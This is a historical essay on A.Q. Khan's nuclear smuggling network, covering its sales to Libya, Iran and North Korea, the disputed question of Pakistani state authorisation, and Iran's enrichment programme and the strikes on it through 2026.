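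Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year. Governments and large corporations normally build plants of this kind. Each P-2 had about a hundred different components, so the network had agreed to supply about a million parts. The Bush administration said the deal earned Khan $100 million. Other accounts say Libya paid that amount, in which case Khan would have kept less, because the suppliers also had to be paid.

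The network also supplied Libya with about two tonnes of uranium gas, which arrived in September 2000 and February 2001. Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium went by air from Pakistan to Libya. American intelligence officials thought that the gas came from North Korea, another of Khan's customers, because plutonium traces on the outside of a container matched samples from that country's main nuclear site. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment replied that the traces showed where the container had been, but not who had filled it.

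In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received papers on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Inspectors reportedly received them two years later in shopping bags from a Pakistani clothes shop. Some were notes in English from lectures by Chinese experts, and the note-takers had added rude remarks about Munir Khan's rival programme. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, infer that the note-takers worked for A.Q. Khan. The papers support the long-standing American suspicion that China had helped Pakistan with weapon design. Libya said it had done nothing with them. The IAEA found no sign of weapon work and concluded that Libya lacked the ability to do it.

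### Tahir and the workshops

Tahir took over his family's trading company in Dubai in 1985, after his father died, and won a contract to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL. Khan treated him like a son and paid for his wedding in 1998. According to Breivik and Toft, the wedding was the only time most members of the network were in one place.

Tahir told the Malaysian police that he first became involved in 1994 or 1995, when Khan asked him to ship used centrifuges to Iran. Other accounts place him at the Dubai meetings of 1987, so he probably played down his own part. He also called the network a loose group with no head, which was in his interest because others have identified him as its chief organiser.

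The network divided Libya's order among workshops in several countries, choosing each for the parts it could make. Most workshops sent their goods to Dubai under false declarations of the final customer, and Tahir's side repacked them for Libya. The IAEA traced equipment to firms or individuals in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain and Turkey. Few people in the workshops are likely to have known what they were making.

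The best-documented workshop is a factory near Kuala Lumpur belonging to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE. It had about thirty permanent staff and made roughly 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise it from April 2002. Urs's father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s and bought machines for the factory, and his brother, Marco, supplied others. The staff thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Urs took back his drawings after each job and erased them from the computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

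The Inspector General of Police concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing. American officials reportedly doubted this, and one reason for caution is that the parent company's owner was a son of Abdullah Badawi, who became prime minister in 2003. However, Malaysian nuclear experts who saw police photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge, so it is believable that an ordinary engineering firm failed to notice. SCOPE's share of the money was also modest. The police valued its order at about 13 million ringgit, roughly $3.4 million at the time. Breivik and Toft give the sum as 13 million US dollars, apparently mistaking the currency.

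In South Africa, Johan Meyer's company, Tradefin, built the equipment for feeding uranium gas into the plant and drawing it off. Meyer admitted to prosecutors that he had known it was for enrichment. Gerhard Wisser, a German whose firm employed Daniel Geiges, allegedly helped organise this work. Geiges had told Coll that he feared for his job and pension. In a BBC documentary late in 2006, he defended the work, saying that the United States had no business dictating which countries could have nuclear weapons. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, allegedly tried to get pipes from South Africa for Libya, which paid for them but never received them.

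Libya also bought its own workshop, known as Machine Shop 1001, to make centrifuge parts. Most of the machines came from or through Spain and Italy, and Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn to use them. Tahir said Peter Griffin had planned the workshop and arranged the training. Griffin denies any part in the exports. British and Emirati investigators looked into his business but closed their inquiries without a prosecution, and he won damages from a London newspaper over a claim that a Malaysian inquiry had found him guilty.

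### The network without its laboratory

In March 2001 Musharraf retired Khan from KRL, together with the chairman of the PAEC, and offered both ceremonial posts as advisers. He gave no reason. A report for the US Congress says Washington had insisted on their removal, and Pakistani officials later cited Khan's corruption. Others thought the army wanted two powerful civilians out of a programme that no longer needed them.

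The sales grew after Khan's dismissal. Libya received the weapon papers at least half a year later. Tahir signed the contract with SCOPE in December 2001, and P-2 parts began to reach Libya in large quantities a year after that. Tahir also said Khan had told him that centrifuges were flown from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 or 2002. The IAEA's overview of the Libyan programme includes no such flight, and Tahir may have meant the samples of 2000. If he had the date right, someone in Pakistan was still helping Khan after he lost his post.

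Khan could carry on because he no longer needed much from KRL. He had copies of the drawings, his associates had the suppliers and the bank accounts, and the customers knew whom to ask. The Libyan order was far too big to fill from KRL's surplus. British intelligence analysts noticed in September 2000, six months before his removal, that the network was preparing to mass-produce parts. The business already ran from Dubai before Khan lost the laboratory, so his removal could not close it. To stop him, Pakistan would have had to arrest him, or at least watch him and keep him from travelling.

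But the network also lacked the laboratory's expertise. Libya had thousands of P-2 components and never received the rotating parts, so it could not complete a single machine. Tradefin, in South Africa, had tried to make rotors and failed. KRL's engineers had needed years to master this work, and Khan could not pass on their tacit knowledge with the drawings. Albright and Hinderstein still thought that Libya could have had a working plant in four or five years, because either the network would have solved the problem or the Libyans would have learned to make the parts in their own workshop. No one can test that estimate, but Libya's slow progress with the simpler P-1 suggests that it was optimistic.

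Making parts in many countries also exposed the network to more people who might talk, and by 2001 some of them already were.

### Watching and waiting

Western agencies had watched Khan since the 1970s, but mostly as a buyer for Pakistan. According to Corera, the CIA and the British service MI6 noticed signs in the late 1990s that he was selling to North Korea and Libya, and set out to penetrate his business network. By about 2000 they had a reasonable idea that he was supplying Libya. American agencies put him under electronic surveillance, The Washington Times (2004) reported, and the intercepts showed companies and contacts from Southeast Asia to Europe.

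German intelligence had a source as well. Ernst Piffl, a businessman convicted in 1998 of exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan, let slip at the end of his trial that he had begun cooperating with the German foreign intelligence service. Khan kept placing orders with Piffl's firm until 2001. The Germans learned from their correspondence about a shipment that Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's from Delft, was to arrange, and the authorities intercepted it.

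The British and Americans disagreed for several years about what to do. They considered sabotaging the factory in Malaysia but decided against it. Acting against Khan was difficult because he was a national hero in Pakistan and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. The agencies also wanted to learn who else was buying before revealing what they knew. Early in 2003, alarmed by Libya's progress, the two governments decided to close the network down.

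While the agencies waited and collected information, the weapon papers reached Libya, and from 2002 members of the network in Dubai were copying centrifuge designs onto CDs. The IAEA later found that much of the network's sensitive information, some of it about weapon design, existed in electronic form. These files were harder to intercept than a ship full of centrifuge parts, because nobody could be sure of finding every copy. If Western governments had moved against the network in 2000, however, they would probably have caught fewer suppliers, and they had not yet found a way to make Pakistan act.

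### Natanz and the BBC China

Inspections in Iran also led towards Khan. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and in February 2003 an IAEA team went inside. Corera recounts that Olli Heinonen, a Finnish inspector, asked his escort how Iran had advanced so far and was told that the information came from the internet. Trevor Edwards, a British inspector who had once worked for URENCO, recognised the machines. Corera says they were identical to the old URENCO design, while Albright and Hinderstein say the inspectors noticed distinctive changes. Either way, the design was URENCO's, and Khan was the obvious link.

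That September the IAEA's governing board asked all countries to help it trace Iran's purchases, a request that Albright and Hinderstein explain was aimed at Pakistan. A Pakistani official later said that Iranians had come to Islamabad that autumn to warn that they would have to admit receiving goods from South Asia. Khan would therefore have been in trouble even without the sales to Libya. But Pakistan could still blame private dealers for the Iranian machines until the Libyan evidence made that much harder.

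Intelligence officers had followed a consignment of SCOPE's parts from Malaysia to Dubai, where Tahir put it aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities, working with the Germans, British and Americans, searched the diverted ship at the port of Taranto. They removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, packed in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo.

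The search missed a crate of centrifuge parts, which the Libyan government reported to the Americans and the IAEA when the ship reached Libya. Tahir said that the ship had also carried a Turkish supplier's goods for the Libyan workshop, and that two weeks after the seizure he sent another consignment of electrical equipment through Dubai without trouble. The Malaysian police found this suspicious and asked why the searchers had taken only the Malaysian goods. The question was fair, although the police also had Malaysia's reputation to defend.

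The seizure probably hastened Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes, which Gaddafi was already considering, though Breivik and Toft attribute the decision to the seizure itself. Gaddafi had been trying since the late 1990s to repair relations with the West, mainly for economic reasons, and Libya was negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States before the ship reached Taranto. CIA and MI6 officers visited Libyan sites twice during those talks, and Corera writes that even then they found it hard to get the Libyans to admit everything. Evidence of a large purchase in progress made it harder for Libya to hold anything back. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was abandoning its weapons programmes.

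A few months earlier, in a New York hotel, the CIA's director, George Tenet, had confronted Musharraf with details of Khan's activities. Musharraf did not arrest Khan then. Early in 2004 Powell called to say that the United States would soon make public what it knew, and Pakistan took Khan into custody, where he made the confession that he repeated on television.

### What happened in court

Pakistan held and questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees but prosecuted none of them. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight other countries by February 2007, with sentences ranging from fines to just over seven years in prison. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, judged that very few members of the network had been successfully prosecuted.

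Rainer Vollmerich received the longest sentence in Breivik and Toft's survey. A court convicted him in 2005 of falsifying papers for goods he sent from Germany through South Africa to Pakistan. That December, Slebos received four months in prison and a large fine, also for exports to Pakistan, and appealed. Both men had supplied Pakistan's own programme, so we can learn little from their convictions about the sales to other countries.

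The cases over the sales to Libya went badly at first. South African police arrested Meyer in September 2004 but released him within a week and dropped the charges. His testimony led them to others. Wisser and Geiges were still awaiting trial in early 2007. In Germany, Lerch's first trial collapsed over procedural mistakes, and four countries had not answered German requests for legal help. Four executives of the Japanese company Mitutoyo pleaded guilty in December 2006 to illegally exporting precision equipment to Malaysia. Inspectors had reportedly found some of the company's machines in Libya. Malaysia detained Tahir without announcing any charges.

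Prosecutors had to prove that a supplier knew what the parts were for, and suppliers could say they thought they were working for the oil industry. Much of the best evidence came from intelligence agencies that had secretly penetrated the network and did not want to reveal their methods in court, and this secrecy protected some of the network's members.

German police arrested Urs Tinner in October 2004, and he spent about four years in custody. His brother, Marco, spent about three. Reports suggested that the family had been working with the CIA, and Urs later said he had helped to end Libya's programme. Swiss prosecutors asked the United States for information and for a long time received none. In May 2008 the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced that the government had shredded the family's files, reportedly some 30,000 documents, to keep them from terrorists or other states. Dick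 Marty, a Swiss senator, objected that the government could have kept them locked away. Critics suspected that the government wanted to hide the family's links with the CIA.

In 2012 a Swiss court sentenced Urs to 50 months, Marco to 41 months, and their father to a suspended sentence. The brothers had already served enough time to avoid returning to prison. If the three did help the CIA, the light sentences may have been fair, but without the files outsiders cannot tell when they began to help or what they sold before that.

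### The "fourth customer"

Towards the end, intelligence agencies listening to the network heard its suppliers talking among themselves about another customer of Khan's. Corera said in 2006 that the agencies still did not know who this was. The talk was hearsay, and the suppliers may have been guessing or may have meant a government that talked to Khan but bought nothing.

Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, so the list of possible customers is long. Egypt and Syria reportedly received offers, but Pakistani investigators said neither offer led to a sale. A witness at a congressional hearing in 2006 said the CIA had evidence of a sale to Syria. Saudi Arabia was also suspected, but the allegations mostly concern agreements with the Pakistani government, and Khan's own part in them is uncertain. In 2012, a writer suggested India as a possible customer. Khan may have been interested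 in some of the countries he visited only as sources of uranium.

Afghanistan was on the list too, when al-Qaeda was based there. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Khan or his associates might have offered help to terrorists. Corera found no evidence that Khan ever had contact with al-Qaeda. Other Pakistani nuclear scientists did meet Osama bin Laden shortly before the attacks of 2001, but they did not belong to the network.

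Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question Khan in person. The IAEA could send him written questions through the authorities, but it could not check the answers they returned. Khan died in 2021. The CDs also make it harder to identify any other buyers, because a buyer who took only files would have left no shipping papers or crates for inspectors to find.

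## Who authorised the sales

On 4 February 2004 Pakistani state television showed Khan asking for forgiveness from Musharraf, who wore a general's uniform. Khan then read a confession to the nation in English, which suggests that the government had foreign viewers in mind. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the authorities had confined him to his house for days beforehand, and he gave no details of who had received the technology or why.

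In the speech, Khan (2004) told viewers that investigators had shown him their evidence and that he had admitted much of it was true. He said he had acted in good faith but made errors of judgement. He also said that his subordinates had followed his instructions and that there had been "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government. He appealed to Pakistanis not to speculate further.

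Musharraf announced the pardon the next day, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004). Khan stayed under house arrest until February 2009. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the army's nuclear secretariat, later said that the pardon had conditions, including that Khan not discuss the subject with journalists. Khan, who knew most about who had approved the sales, therefore avoided trial by saying that nobody had approved them and then keeping quiet.

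### The retractions

Some critics told the Taipei Times (2004) that Khan had agreed to a version of events that made the army look good in exchange for a promise not to prosecute him. Relatives of the detained KRL staff said that Khan had confessed under duress (Southeast Missourian, *Top nuclear scientist takes blame for technology leaks*). Kidwai denied this. C3S, an Indian research group, reports that he said Khan had amended the statement in his own handwriting and that independent Pakistani observers could inspect it. The amendments would show that Khan had read the statement closely, but he may still not have been free to refuse it.

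Khan had told investigators something different before the broadcast. A senior official said Khan had named Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, as the man who urged him to share nuclear technology with Iran. After his release, Khan again implicated others. In accounts that had leaked by 2010, he repeatedly described top politicians and officers as deeply involved, and Arms Control Wonk (2010) suggested that he did not want to take the blame alone. In 2011 he told *Der Spiegel* that he had been "stabbed in the back by the very people who benefited most from my work", meaning the army, according to TIME. That July, when the letter attributed to Jon Byong Ho came out, he claimed to have handed over more than $3 million of North Korean money himself and said the military had later approved his help, according to Dawn's *Gen (retd) Karamat, Lt-Gen (retd) Zulfiqar deny charge* (2011).

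Khan blamed others before he needed a pardon, took all the blame to get one, and blamed others again once he had it. Neither his confession nor his retractions are enough on their own to establish who authorised the sales.

### The letter to his wife

The letter of 10 December 2003 deserves more weight, because Khan wrote it eight weeks before the confession and probably before any bargain existed. In it he told his wife to "take a tough stand" if the government turned on him. He wrote that a General Imtiaz, "probably with the blessings of" Beg and the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, whose first government lasted from 1988 to 1990, had asked him and a colleague to give drawings and components to the Iranians. He also wrote that Jehangir Karamat, army chief in the late 1990s, had taken $3 million from the North Koreans through him and asked Khan to give them drawings and machines.

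The full text also changes the meaning of the remark about $1 million from Iran. Khan wrote it in the margin, right after noting that the goods had gone through a Dr Niazi, the Bhutto family's dentist and confidant. He was probably accusing Niazi of taking the money, not admitting he had taken it himself.

But Khan was preparing a threat, not keeping a private record like his letters to Aziz Khan in the 1970s. He told his wife to pass the details to Simon Henderson and a Dutch newspaper, and claimed to have hidden proof somewhere safe. The accusations over Iran are also suspiciously hard to check. Imtiaz, whom he accused most directly, was dead by early 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*, Khan had apparently also written to his Iranian clients, urging them to tell inspectors that their Pakistani contacts were dead.

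The dates are also a problem, because Iran made its first purchase in 1987, when Zia ruled and neither Beg nor Bhutto was in office. Khan named no one in connection with Libya, his largest customer. He mentioned selling it conventional weapons and complained in general terms about the "dirty" things that "they" had made him do in connection with Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to The Washington Times (2010), Khan's letter stated that the military had full knowledge of the deals with all three countries, but the text does not go that far.

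### Rogue, agent or something between

In his memoirs, Musharraf called the sales a "one-man act" in which neither the government nor the army had taken part. He put it differently in 2010, telling The Washington Times that the "massive network" had belonged to the Pakistani government and its intelligence services, and that Khan might have had a separate one for selling. This account served Musharraf's interests, but independent writers have said something similar. Tertrais (2007), in *Understanding the Nature of the A.Q. Khan Network*, calls the export business "a privatized subsidiary" of a larger, state-based network.

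Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan report by Pakistan ISI*, presented as the work of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military intelligence service, supports part of Musharraf's account. It states that in 1976 the head of the enrichment project received a free hand to acquire everything by any means, and that Zia's policy was to "beg, borrow or steal". This permission covered buying but not selling, although Khan used the same secrecy and many of the same companies for both.

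Christopher Clary made a more careful case for the lone-actor explanation, though in 2004 he had found that neither explanation fitted the evidence. In *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (2004), he pointed out that Beg's three years as army chief did not cover all the dealings with Iran, and that Libya's payments were "chump change" beside a Pakistani defence budget of nearly $3 billion a year. By the following year he had come to favour the lone-actor explanation. Dawn quotes his thesis as saying that Khan was "largely a free actor", because for the state the dangers were "too great, the benefits too small". The obvious beneficiaries were Khan and his associates, as their bank accounts showed.

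This is a good argument that the sales were not a considered state policy, but a weaker one that no generals were involved. An officer who took a bribe or wanted an alliance with Iran would not have weighed the risks as a government should. Pakistani leaders may also have seen less danger than Clary did. Washington had tolerated their own bomb throughout the 1980s, and it did not punish the Pakistani state for Khan's sales either.

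Clary's access to Pakistani officials strengthened his work but may also have biased it. One of his thesis advisers was Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier. In the notes to a 2023 article, Clary mentions accompanying him to early interviews for Feroz Khan's history of the bomb programme. Clary probably learned some of what he knows about how the army supervised KRL from people who had served in it.

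Henderson, who received the 2003 letter, has always found it hard to believe that the military did not know what Khan was doing. Musharraf said he learned of the sales from the Americans in 2003, a claim that Husain Haqqani, later Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, called "incredible". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator*, the Pakistani defence analyst Siddiqua argued that the army chiefs must have known because the army controlled the programme. Their reasoning is sensible, but none of them had a document showing that the military knew.

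*A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of a 2007 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, concludes that Khan initiated most of the deals himself, though he neither acted entirely alone nor simply followed state orders. It says that the state's part varied from buyer to buyer, and that officials who knew of a sale were complicit in it but had not necessarily authorised it. The study calls Beg's direct involvement unconfirmed, but its editor, Mark Fitzpatrick, told Dawn that Beg had "encouraged" the sales.

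The distinction between knowing and authorising fits Pakistani officials' accounts of their own inquiries. In 1989 the head of the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that A.Q. Khan was meeting suspicious people in Dubai. The president warned A.Q. Khan to be careful and to stay clear of the ISI. He may only have wanted to protect Pakistan's own purchases, many of which went through Dubai, but he alerted the suspect and did not increase surveillance of him. Karamat ordered an audit of KRL in 1996, and the politicians soon dropped it. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif ordered another in 1998 under American pressure. The ISI produced hundreds of pages about A.Q. Khan's money, and again nobody stopped him.

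The business was not entirely hidden. At a trade fair in Karachi in 2000, a representative of Khan Research Laboratories told a visitor that everything in the laboratory's glossy brochure was for sale, including all the components of an enrichment plant. Someone in the government very likely saw the brochure.

### Iran: an offer the government refused

Zia's former officials insist that he never approved sensitive help to Iran. They argue that his strong Sunni beliefs set him against Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's Shia leader. He also stood to lose American aid. No one has produced evidence that he knew of the 1987 sale.

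After Zia's death in 1988, Beg wanted Pakistan to join Iran and Afghanistan in what he called "strategic defiance" of the United States. The American ambassador, Robert Oakley, and Henry Rowen of the Defense Department said Beg had threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. According to two unnamed former Pakistani officials, Iran's president, Hashemi Rafsanjani, asked Benazir Bhutto in 1989 to consent to a weapons deal that Beg had initiated, and she refused. Beg said instead that the Iranians had approached her with an offer of $4 billion. Bhutto said that officers and scientists had come to her several times wanting to export nuclear technology, though she had set a policy against it in December 1988.

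Several sources report that Beg's successor and the Iranians made a further agreement in 1991 to trade weapons technology for oil. Oakley said that Sharif and Ghulam Ishaq Khan told Rafsanjani that Pakistan would not carry it out.

Pakistani leaders discussed selling to Iran more than once, and as far as anyone knows the formal answer was always no. The prices suggest that the deal Beg talked about was not the one that took place. He spoke of billions, while Khan's associates sold the first drawings and parts for about $3 million. The sales grew from 1994, after Beg and Ghulam Ishaq Khan had left office. A.Q. Khan could easily have concluded from the generals' talk that helping Iran would not get him into trouble, but there is no evidence that anyone ordered him to do it.

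### North Korea: the strongest case against the state

Khan's foreign associates ran the sales to Iran and Libya, but only Khan and other Pakistanis are known to have taken part in the North Korean deal. Pakistan's government had approved the trade in missiles and other arms, and military aircraft or charter planes linked to the air force probably carried the centrifuges too. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean who defected, said the two countries had agreed in the summer of 1996 to exchange missiles for enrichment technology. Khan reportedly claimed that three successive army chiefs, Abdul Waheed, Karamat and Musharraf, had known about the deal.

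If Khan told the truth, there is a second precedent for such a trade. In the 2003 letter he wrote that KRL had set up a centrifuge plant for China at Hanzhong and sent 135 planeloads of equipment there. He is the only source for that number, but the institute also thought that exports to China were possible, and that the government had probably approved them if they took place. Pakistani leaders who had already repaid one government with centrifuges might not have hesitated to do the same for another.

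Musharraf's memoirs weaken his claim that he learned of the sales only in 2003. He wrote that early in 1999, as army chief, he discovered that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers had received secret briefings at KRL. He summoned Khan, who denied it, and the matter ended there.

The best evidence in Musharraf's favour is a raid in 2000. Acting on a foreign tip, the ISI searched a plane bound for North Korea that was supposed to be carrying irregular cargo for Khan. It found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. If the army had approved the cargo, it had no reason to look for it, unless it wanted to impress the foreigners who had sent the tip. The raid makes it less likely that Musharraf was directing the trade by then, but does little to show who began it under his predecessors.

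Payment is the other clue. Little is publicly known about what North Korea paid, apart from unexplained money in several KRL scientists' accounts, even though Pakistan's government had good reason to publish any proof that Khan sold the machines for his own profit. If North Korea paid in missiles, the Pakistani state benefited. That makes it more likely than not that at least one army chief approved the sales, but it doesn't prove it.

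### Libya: mostly a private business

Pakistan had little to gain from arming Libya. Relations had been poor since Zia hanged Gaddafi's friend Bhutto in 1979, and they revived only when Musharraf visited Libya in 2000. Most of Libya's order came from workshops abroad, and much of it came after Khan's removal from KRL. The institute classes the sale as almost entirely a private transaction, and doubts that a government would have given away its warhead drawings as a bonus in a centrifuge deal.

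Some of the goods, however, came from Pakistan. The two sample P-2 centrifuges had run in its own programme, and at least one container of uranium gas originated there. Someone in the laboratory or at the airport must have helped, or at least asked no questions. In 2002, a year after his dismissal, Khan was still travelling to Africa with senior KRL staff. Musharraf had removed him from the laboratory because he would not explain his foreign contacts, but then let him keep those contacts. Musharraf seems to have been avoiding a public quarrel with a national hero more than following a policy.

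### The missing record

The documents that could settle who authorised the sales are in Pakistan. The government has never published the 12-page confession Khan signed, and the record of his interrogation is also secret, apart from the text on the Fox site. The army ran that interrogation while it was itself a suspect in the trade. Flight manifests for North Korea, KRL's shipping papers and the bank records behind the audits would be better evidence, because officials made them before anyone needed an excuse.

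In 2010 Musharraf defended his refusal to let foreign investigators question Khan, saying that Pakistan had interrogated him and given the United States the information. But in 2005, more than a year after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush had privately told Vladimir Putin at the White House that he kept asking Musharraf what Khan and his colleagues had said. "Either he's getting nothing, or he's not being forthcoming," Bush added, according to Zee Business' *Declassified transcripts show Putin warned Bush about Pakistan’s nuclear risks*. The National Security Archive obtained transcripts of Bush's meetings with Putin through a lawsuit and published them in December 2025.

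In late April 2006 Pakistan released the last of Khan's detained colleagues, and on 2 May it declared the case closed. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) objected that closing the case hid how far state agencies had been complicit. No Pakistani court heard a witness under oath in the case, and Khan died in 2021 without producing the proof he had told his wife about.

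Later writing has tended towards the middle position. *Pakistan's Nuclear Programme and the AQ Khan Proliferation Network*, an Indian article, follows a 2018 work by the scholar Hassan Abbas in describing "occasional albeit tacit approval of the State". That reading is reasonable, but it rests largely on evidence that was already available in 2007.

### Three answers and three remedies

If the sales were state policy, the remedy is to penalise the state, and American law provided for cutting off aid to governments that spread nuclear technology. Blaming Khan alone made a cutoff easier to avoid. In March 2003 the State Department told Congress that the facts about transfers to North Korea did not warrant sanctions. The Arms Control Association called blaming individuals a "time-tested" way around the law. Washington wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, so it too had a motive to believe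 Khan's confession.

If Khan acted without state approval, the remedy is better supervision. Clary wrote that four agencies screened new recruits to the nuclear programme, but senior staff were vetted only by their own organisations, so Khan in effect vouched for himself. The officers who guarded KRL were close to retirement and hoped he would find them work. NTI's *A.Q. Khan Revelations* adds that the export rules of 2000 still exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence. Audits, outside vetting and a law without that exemption would address all these weaknesses, and foreign governments could help pay for them.

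These measures would do much less to stop a business that leaders tolerated. By 2000 Khan already needed formal approval to travel abroad, but he ignored the rule. The ISI had reported on him since 1989, but presidents and prime ministers preferred not to act on its reports. The remedy in that case is to increase the penalty for looking away. The Arms Control Association wanted the United States to withhold a $3 billion aid package until Pakistan gave it full access to Khan, and according to the Congressional Research Service some members of Congress introduced bills to tie aid to Pakistan's cooperation. Instead, the Bush administration's secretary of state, Colin Powell, announced on 18 March 2004, six weeks after the broadcast, that Pakistan would become a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to obtain American military equipment.

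## What the buyers gained, up to 2026

Libya paid the Khan network far more than any other known customer and got the least for its money. When Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in December 2003, his engineers had got no further than small trial groups of centrifuges. American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee the next month.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, attributes the failure to Libya itself. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya's political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have prevented it from running one.

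In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery also points to weak motives, since Gaddafi may have meant the programme partly as a bargaining chip. If he did, it helped him for a while. Washington lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But Gaddafi had been seeking a settlement since the late 1990s and had made other concessions, so giving up the centrifuges probably won him only part of this. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government declared that the Americans had talked Libya into disarming so that they could attack it. Kemp warned in 2014 that American support for the Arab uprisings might lead other governments to rethink the value of nuclear weapons.

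### Iran: from drawings to a working plant

In the late 1980s Iran could not build centrifuges from the drawings it had bought, and the centrifuges it had in the 1990s broke. In April 2006, 19 years after buying the first drawings, it announced that it had enriched uranium to the low level that power reactors use. For years its main centrifuge was the IR-1, its own version of the P-1. The Iranians knew the design was poor, but according to Montgomery they could not test a newer type until 2009. He adds that after investigators exposed the network, knowledge of the designs helped foreign governments sabotage Iran's plant, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged centrifuges at Natanz.

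These setbacks delayed Iran without stopping it. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and reaching 60 per cent takes most of the work required.

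Greg Treverton, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, and the writer Tom Arms give Khan most of the credit or blame for Iran's nuclear programme. In The New World's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, they trace the Israeli bombing of Iran directly to the papers in Khan's briefcase, and claim that any Iranian bomb would derive from the plans he stole. They date Khan's first letter to Bhutto more than a year too late, and pass over the two decades in which Iranian engineers struggled with what they had bought. But some of Iran's newer centrifuges did grow out of the P-2 drawings that it received from the network in 1996.

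### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, according to a later IAEA report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three of the sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants other than the new one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

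Israel also killed several senior Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, presumably because their experience was harder to replace than buildings. Iran lacked such people in 1987, but by 2025 it had engineers who had run centrifuges for nearly twenty years, and bombing could not eliminate all of their knowledge.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled that agreement ten weeks later, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution about Iran's nuclear programme.

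The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war across the Middle East. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and nuclear sites were attacked again.

In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that inspectors had managed a routine visit to the power reactor at Bushehr but had not seen any of the bombed sites for almost a year. The agency had lost track of the uranium stored at those sites, including the 440 kilograms. Grossi described a "widespread impression" that month that the stockpile was still near the Isfahan plant. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

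The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, and that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Tabnak pointed out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any. Grossi had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could return only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's terms had been met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran at the IAEA of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

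Iran acquired an enrichment industry and came close to producing bomb material, then lost most of its plants in two wars that its enemies justified largely by citing that programme. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the uranium the country could recover.

### Pakistan as go-between

Pakistan, which supplied Iran's first centrifuges, now carries messages between Iran and the United States. The Tribune's *Pakistan — from ‘nuclear bazaar’ to diplomatic broker*, an Indian commentary, traces this role to June 2025, when Trump hosted Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, for a private lunch at the White House. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in spring 2026. In June, Pakistan and Qatar brokered an accord that briefly halted the fighting and promised talks on enrichment and Iran's uranium stockpile. The truce broke down, and each side accused the other of violating it.

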